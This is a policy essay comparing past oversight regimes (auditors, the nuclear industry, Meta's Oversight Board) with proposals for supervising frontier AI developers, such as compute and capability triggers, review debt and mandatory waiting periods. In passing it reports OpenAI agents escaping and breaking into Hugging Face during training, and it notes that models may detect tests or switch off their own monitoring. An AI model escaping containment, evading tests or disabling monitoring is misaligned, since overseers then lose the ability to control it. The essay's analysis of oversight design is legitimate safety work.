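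Enron's fees made up well under 1% of its auditor Andersen's worldwide revenue, but losing Enron could have ended the career of the partner in charge of the audit. Anthropic accounts for a similarly small share of revenue at its evaluator, Accenture, which therefore gives little reassurance about Accenture's independence. (Accenture grew out of Andersen's consulting business and separated from it in 2000.)

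Researchers disagreed at the time about how often consulting fees corrupt an audit. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies which bought more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. In the same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no evidence that consulting fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Most auditors with the same conflict of interest never had a scandal like Enron, so the fees were at most part of its cause.

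The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors the job of hiring and paying the auditors. It also created a public board that inspects audit firms and gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies. A company still pays its own auditor, but it can't punish the inspectors by cutting their budget.

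Auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed rules that took decades to develop. Investigators could use those rules to show that some of Enron's partnerships belonged on its balance sheet. No comparable rules exist for judging whether an AI model is safe, so a compromised evaluator could more easily pass off a lenient judgement as an honest one. Enron's losses fell mainly on its employees and investors, while an AI failure could harm people who had no connection with the developer.

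### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that a valve had stuck in a similar way 18 months earlier at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. Engineers at the manufacturer had urged the company to send out new instructions, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Similarly, OpenAI's first sightings of its escaping agents got lost inside the company.

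By the end of that year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it and pays for it. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect and grade each site about every two years. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but at an annual meeting with their peers, chief executives hear how their plants compare. It also shares lessons from minor failures at one plant with the rest.

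The institute can't close a plant. Its influence depends partly on a mutual insurer, founded in 1980, which covers only the institute's members and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor, if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Like the banks in a clearing house, the owners can therefore lose money through each other's mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that keeps inspectors at each plant, backs all of this up with the power to order a shutdown.

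Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how much the institute needed that agency. For years, the institute criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, with little effect. In March 1987, the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board for change, and two of the company's top executives left.

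Automatic emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. Not all of this improvement was due to the institute, because the Commission also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Inspectors from both bodies missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in March 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The Commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

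Peer review was easier for nuclear power companies than it would be for AI developers. In the 1980s, most electricity companies had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a visitor from another plant how they trained operators. By contrast, engineers from Google could learn valuable secrets by inspecting OpenAI's training runs. AI developers do share one motive with the nuclear industry, since a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them. But none of them depends on an insurer that checks its peer review grades, or faces a federal agency that can shut it down.

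### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board after several scandals over what it allowed on Facebook. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. It chose the first co-chairs and helped them select the other early members, but the Board now leads the selection of new members, who serve fixed terms. The Board publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.

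Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on individual posts and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, though "in part" could cover some very small changes. Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies set up similar bodies with irrevocable funding and members who can be removed only for cause, and that the companies be required to answer every recommendation in public.

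The money and the fixed terms seem to have let the Board criticise Meta freely. In 2021 it said publicly that the company hadn't been fully forthcoming about a system that treated prominent users more leniently. But it said this only after journalists had revealed the scale of the system, so even a well-protected overseer can miss what the company doesn't disclose.

Meta also decides what the Board may rule on. The Board can order the company to restore a post, but it can't change the ranking systems that determine how many people see it. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These decisions affected far more posts than the Board had ever reviewed. Three months later, the Board complained that Meta had acted hastily, but it had no power to reverse the decisions. An AI company could similarly create an independent panel to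 rule on individual chatbot refusals while keeping decisions about training for itself.

Yoshino and Lemos argue that restraining private power is fundamentally the same problem in social media and AI. That is reasonable for funding and appointments, but less so for timing. Meta can undo much of the harm of wrongly deleting a post by restoring it months later, but a late ruling on a dangerous AI model may come after someone has used it in an attack.

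### Who paid, who appointed and who could stop

| Case | Who pays the overseer | Who appoints it | Who could stop the activity | When oversight tightened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US clearing houses | Member banks | Member banks | The clearing house, by expelling a member | Often after panics |
| Credit Suisse | Banks, through compulsory levies | The Swiss government | FINMA | After the 2008 rescue and again after 2023 |
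| Boeing | Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs | Boeing, under FAA oversight | The FAA | After two crashes |
| Enron | Enron | Enron's board | Andersen, by refusing to sign the accounts | After the bankruptcy |
| US nuclear power | Plant owners pay the institute, and their fees fund most of the Commission | The industry for the institute; the president and Senate for the Commission | The Commission | After Three Mile Island |
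| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust that Meta funded | Meta at first, now mainly the Board | The Board, for individual posts only | After several scandals |

The industry paid for its own oversight in every case, so industry money alone doesn't explain the failures. It matters more whether the company being overseen can stop paying. Enron could have hired another auditor, but Credit Suisse had to pay the levy that funds FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. Even with secure funding, FINMA didn't act in time.

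FINMA, the FAA, Andersen and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each had a strong power that they used late or not at all. Stopping a company causes an immediate, visible loss, while the disaster it might prevent is uncertain. An official who grounds a safe aircraft will quickly face angry airlines. Anyone with the power to halt a frontier AI model would face the same pressure, with more money at stake.

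Oversight tightened after a disaster in nearly every case, and Swiss and American lawmakers had loosened it during the quiet years beforehand. But these examples make oversight failures look more common than they are, because inquiries study crashes and bankruptcies, not banks that raised capital in time. Flying on a large American airline became extremely safe under the same FAA that misjudged the 737 MAX.

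### Why AI is harder, and the case for crude rules

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that every older mechanism they studied dealt with something that changed more slowly than frontier AI. Engineers still use much of what they learned about reactors in the 1980s, while a test designed for this year's AI model may be useless for the next one. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

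The damage from an AI failure may also spread further than that from the meltdown at Three Mile Island, which stayed mostly inside the plant. Banking is closer to AI in this respect, because the fall of one large bank can endanger others around the world. Supervisors responded to this risk by forming the Basel Committee, which now sets common standards for banks in 28 jurisdictions. The committee has no power to enforce them, and governments still compete. After about 2015, Switzerland avoided adopting international standards before rival financial centres did. An AI developer's home government could likewise avoid adopting AI standards before China or the United States does.

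Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people shouldn't wait for a complete system. They collected fifty older mechanisms, from the referee to the flight recorder, and found that almost all began as a single rule at a single point, which someone adopted without waiting for everyone else. The clearing house, for example, started as a convenient way to settle cheques. This history suggests that AI oversight needn't wait until the science of testing matures. But the list contains mechanisms that lasted, so crude rules that achieved nothing are less likely to appear on it.

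Crude rules also took a long time to improve. The Federal Reserve opened 61 years after New York's clearing house, with several severe panics in between. Society could survive those panics and learn from them, which may not be true of the worst AI failures. The nuclear industry moved much faster, founding its institute within nine months of Three Mile Island, but it already had a federal regulator that could close its plants.

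## Making oversight grow with capability and influence

Even a crude rule needs a trigger, a measurable event that brings it into force. If lawmakers set the trigger too low, companies with fairly harmless models pay for oversight they don't need, but a trigger set too high lets models become dangerous before oversight begins.

### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | How to measure it | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
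| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Count the operations used in training | Gains from better methods, or from letting a model reason for longer before it answers | Stay just under the limit, or train a small model on a larger one's output |
| Dangerous capability | Test the model on tasks such as hacking | Dangers without a good test, and abilities the model hides | Test half-heartedly, or reword the threshold |
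| Revenue or users | Read the company's accounts and usage records | A powerful model that nobody outside the company uses yet | Split the business into several companies |
| Internal deployment | Record when staff first use a model for ordinary work | Accidents during training and testing | Label ordinary work as testing |
| AI's share of AI research | Compare the speed of progress with past years, survey staff, and check who or what ran the experiments | Speed-ups that appear in test scores only months later | Credit the speed-up to new staff or more computers |

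Compute is the easiest measure to check in advance, because a developer has to plan how many chips it will use, but a fixed limit goes out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, California's limit, using about 2 × 10²⁵ a year later. Ball adds that several older thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. A fixed limit can also eventually cover even small companies whose models are years behind.

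Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but developers mostly write the thresholds themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, less than two months after publishing it. The company said that readers had found the original wording unclear and that the substance had barely changed. That may well be true, but a developer close to a threshold could reword it for a worse reason. Such changes should therefore require approval from an outside body.

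*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) has the most detailed design for internal deployment. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The hash stops the developer from testing one version and using another. The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a developer couldn't avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

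The rule would still have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were in training and testing at the time. Training needs its own trigger, and planned compute is the obvious candidate because it is specific to the run about to start.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's safety framework has the best-developed version of the fifth trigger. It measures the pace of progress instead of AI's share of the work. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also crosses it if the company observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration.

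The speed-up is hard to measure even with good access. METR spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR put the speed-up at roughly two times, but that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. A law triggered at "twice as fast" would therefore apply or not depending on which method an official chose. Staff surveys don't settle the matter, because METR's earlier research found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

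A trigger set at AI doing half of the research labour would go off much earlier than one set at a doubling of the pace of progress, as a calculation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, helps to show. Suppose better methods and more computing power used to contribute equally to progress. If the pace of progress doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, methods must contribute three times as much. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their own work has to speed up even more. Cotra uses a simple economic model to estimate a four- to ninefold speed-up, then raises this to about tenfold because the easy improvements run out sooner. If researchers get ten times as much done, AI arguably supplies nine-tenths of the labour.

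Anthropic's own filings show how late a company may notice a significant acceleration. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify one until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Acting on forecasts avoids waiting for test scores that lag behind current research. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models.

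Crossing the threshold also changed less than its name suggests. Even a well-measured trigger achieves little if it leads only to work the company had already planned. GovAI reports that Anthropic has committed to pursue certain goals on its safety roadmap once the threshold is crossed. According to Zinner, the company's plans include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to look for insider threats from both people and AI. The company's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

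### Why capability and influence need separate triggers

A company with 40 employees and no customers might have a model that can break into banks. It would need secure computers, expert testers and somebody outside the company who can stop the model. Another company might have a mediocre chatbot that 800 million people use for news, schoolwork and medical questions. It would need rules on privacy, manipulation and what happens to hospitals if its service fails. It might also need independent directors, because so many people depend on its decisions.

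A law that combines both measures in one test will regulate either the small company too little or the large one too much. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with both a large training run and high revenue, so the small company is exempt. If meeting either threshold triggered every duty, the large company would have to pay for extensive tests of hacking skills that its chatbot obviously lacks. Separate triggers would subject the small company to oversight of its capabilities, the large one to oversight of its influence, and OpenAI to both.

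Influence also matters because it can weaken the overseers. A company with a trillion-dollar valuation can outspend a regulator, hire away its staff and threaten to move jobs elsewhere. As a developer grows, the law could do more to protect its overseers' independence, for example by securing their funding and requiring inspectors to wait before they work for the company.

Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a company's research practices matter as much as any one product. This works well for oversight based on a company's influence. Oversight based on capability still has to track individual models, since an official who orders a halt must be able to say which versions to shut down. A law could do both by placing a whole company under supervision once any one of its models is sufficiently dangerous.

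### A named owner, an outside stop and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* has a design that a single company could begin without waiting for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues would build it up in this order:

1. The developer names a senior person as the owner of each consequential decision. Before acting, it records the evidence, the objections and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. This covers early choices, such as which incidents to class as minor, as well as releases.
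2. Each AI agent gets a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date.
3. The developer publishes who holds each power and who can override them. It also publishes how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.
4. Under a contract, an outside supervisor gains the authority to stop a short list of actions: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A pooled fund pays the supervisor, and the developer can't dismiss them.
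5. A law makes these arrangements compulsory.

One open question about the July incident is who approved restarting OpenAI's tests. The first step would have helped to answer it, because the record would name whoever approved the restart. Supervisors would read the whole record, while the public would get a summary without the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

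Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the first three steps don't stop anything, and that these are the only steps a company can take alone. But they argue that a company loses little by going first, because publishing who decides gives away no technical secrets. The outside stop would take effect only when a set number of developers had signed the contract, so no company would be bound by it while its rivals were not.

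The contract is a good way to begin, but it is weaker later, because a company facing a halt to years of work could leave the contract or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. Few of them have put that kind of pressure on a frontier developer so far, so the contract would mainly bind companies that already wanted to cooperate.

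### Review debt: a worked example

The two published times help reveal review debt, which builds up when a developer works on the next generation of models while safety questions about the previous one remain unresolved. Suppose one outside team reviews a developer's models in order, taking 120 days for each, and the first model arrives on day 0 of a 360-day year.

| | New model every 90 days | New model every 45 days |
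| --- | --- | --- |
| Models in the year | 4 | 8 |
| Completed reviews | 3 | 3 |
| Models without a completed review | 1 | 5 |
| When the third model's review ends | As the fifth model arrives | As the ninth model arrives |
| Models without a review after two years | 2 | 10 |

The developer doubled its speed, but the number of unreviewed models grew fivefold. The team could skip ahead to the newest model, and that makes sense if the older ones are no longer in use. But if the developer trained the new model with the same methods, or with an older model's help, it may have inherited problems that nobody has looked for.

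Hiring more reviewers solves only part of this. Three teams could complete nine reviews a year, enough to cover the eight models a developer introduces at a pace of one every 45 days. But each review would still take 120 days, and two newer models would arrive before it ended. For the findings to affect the next model, either the review has to get shorter or the developer has to wait for it, which would limit the developer to three models a year.

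These figures don't amount to a safety score, because no ratio of building time to checking time proves that a model is safe. A developer that builds a model in 90 days and has it checked in 30 looks careful, but it could get the same ratio by removing the hardest questions from the review. A slow review may be thorough, or the reviewers may have spent months waiting for access.

Counting reviews has the same weakness. If one model in four is unreviewed, it might be a minor update or the first model that can switch off its own monitoring. A review can also end with serious questions still open, so a developer can have review debt even after completing every review.

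Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore treat the two times as a warning sign. They want each developer to publish in advance what it must finish before taking the next step, such as specified tests, reviews of serious incidents and an explicit decision on each remaining uncertainty. The supervisor should measure both times, because a company could make itself look slower and more careful by changing when it counts a model as started or finished.

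### Licensed private overseers

If reviews have to change as quickly as models do, a government agency may struggle to keep up. Ball proposes that private organisations do the work under government supervision:

1. A law lets the government authorise several private bodies to oversee AI developers.
2. A developer chooses to join one of them. The body checks whether the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires.
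3. A certified developer gains protection from some lawsuits, namely tort claims over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.
4. The government supervises the private bodies and compares how well their different methods work.

Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the UN's scientific panel on AI lists a similar arrangement, called regulatory markets, among its options. The main attraction of this arrangement is speed, because a private body could replace an outdated test in weeks, while a legislature might need years to amend a law. Several bodies could also try different approaches at once.

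But developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient overseer, and an overseer that failed too many of them would lose business. Enron's auditor faced a milder version of this pressure. Ball's proposal includes safeguards to stop overseers from competing by lowering their standards, but these depend on officials being able to tell an efficient overseer from a lax one. That is difficult if the government lacks the expertise that made private overseers attractive. The government could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning an overseer to each developer and paying the overseers from a compulsory fund. Overseers could still compete to invent better tests.

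The legal protection is also controversial. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that complying with AI rules should not shield a company from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees. Ball defends the shield by arguing that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, and the protection covers only customers' misuse.

That limit makes the bargain fairer, but it also gives developers less reason to accept oversight of their most dangerous internal work. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself has no customers who could misuse that model, so the shield is of little use to the company. No customer was involved in the attack on Hugging Face either. Private overseers therefore look more promising for preventing misuse than for preventing loss of control, unless a law requires every frontier developer to have one.

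### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes a compulsory system. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes most of its terms:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
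2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to accept them, as Anthropic already does.
4. **A speed limit.** For its first 60 to 90 days, a significantly more capable model may not help to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
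5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. This goes further than his own company's proposal, which applied the government's blocking power to deployment.

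The speed limit, the newest idea, targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. Developers have used AI for small parts of this work for years, but Amodei is concerned about a future model that builds its successor without any human understanding the process. A waiting period is a clearer rule than a ban on "self-improvement", because officials can count days more easily than they can judge how much human involvement is enough. But someone still has to decide which uses of a new model count as improving future ones.

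Critics argue that a waiting period would barely slow AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In their forecast, the delay is about four months, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing would provide "an extra year or two". Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even assuming that the rule covers every small improvement.

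Amodei's best reply is that the agency could lengthen the wait as models improve. The AI Futures Project has itself discussed a lag of nine months, according to annawang. Even a short wait gives testers time with a new model before the company starts using it to change its own code and experiments. In the example above, 60 days would cover half of a 120-day review. The wait is therefore easier to defend as guaranteed time for testing than as a way to slow development, and an agency could set its length by how long an adequate review takes.

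### Anthropic's delay in 2026

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to judge that number without knowing how serious the issues were, but a company worried that its models could be stolen or escape has good reason to fix such issues before it trains a stronger one.

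As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for the whole industry.

The two measures slow AI progress by very different amounts. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers could keep finding better methods while the big training run was delayed. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

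Both figures come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not fully independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. Still, in both estimates, pausing one part of the work delays progress by much less than the length of the pause, while a rule that delays every new model even briefly has a cumulative effect.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver should stop. That criticism is fair if a catastrophe is only months away. But Amodei's measures let Anthropic practise slowing down, and they show other companies and lawmakers that a developer can slow down and stay in business. The measures would be more convincing if an outside party checked them. Anthropic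 decides which models advance the frontier and what counts as research on capabilities, but it could file a fingerprint of each new model with METR and let METR's embedded team confirm the dates.

### When rivals continue

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's figure of two to three days. Customers comparing products in the spring may well notice that Anthropic's new model is six weeks late, even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. A delay can therefore hurt a company commercially while adding only a little safety.

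Rivals also limit what a larger sacrifice could achieve, because one developer can postpone a danger by no more than its lead. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability 30 days before anyone else, but holds back for 42 days. A rival gets there first, so the world gains 30 days and Anthropic ends up 12 days behind. With a 60-day lead, the same restraint would have gained the full 42 days. If Anthropic had already been behind, its restraint would have gained the world no time, although its own model might still be safer.

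*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company's framework always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic does keep some promises whatever its rivals do, including access controls on models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but those are a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead. Self-improvement is harder to give up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

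A law would solve the problem among American companies, since all of them would have to wait, but it would not bind developers in China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

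They disagree largely about how much extra time safety work needs. If a few months are enough, the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and a waiting period for all American developers might provide most of that time. If it needs years, no American law can provide them without giving up the lead, so China would have to slow down too.
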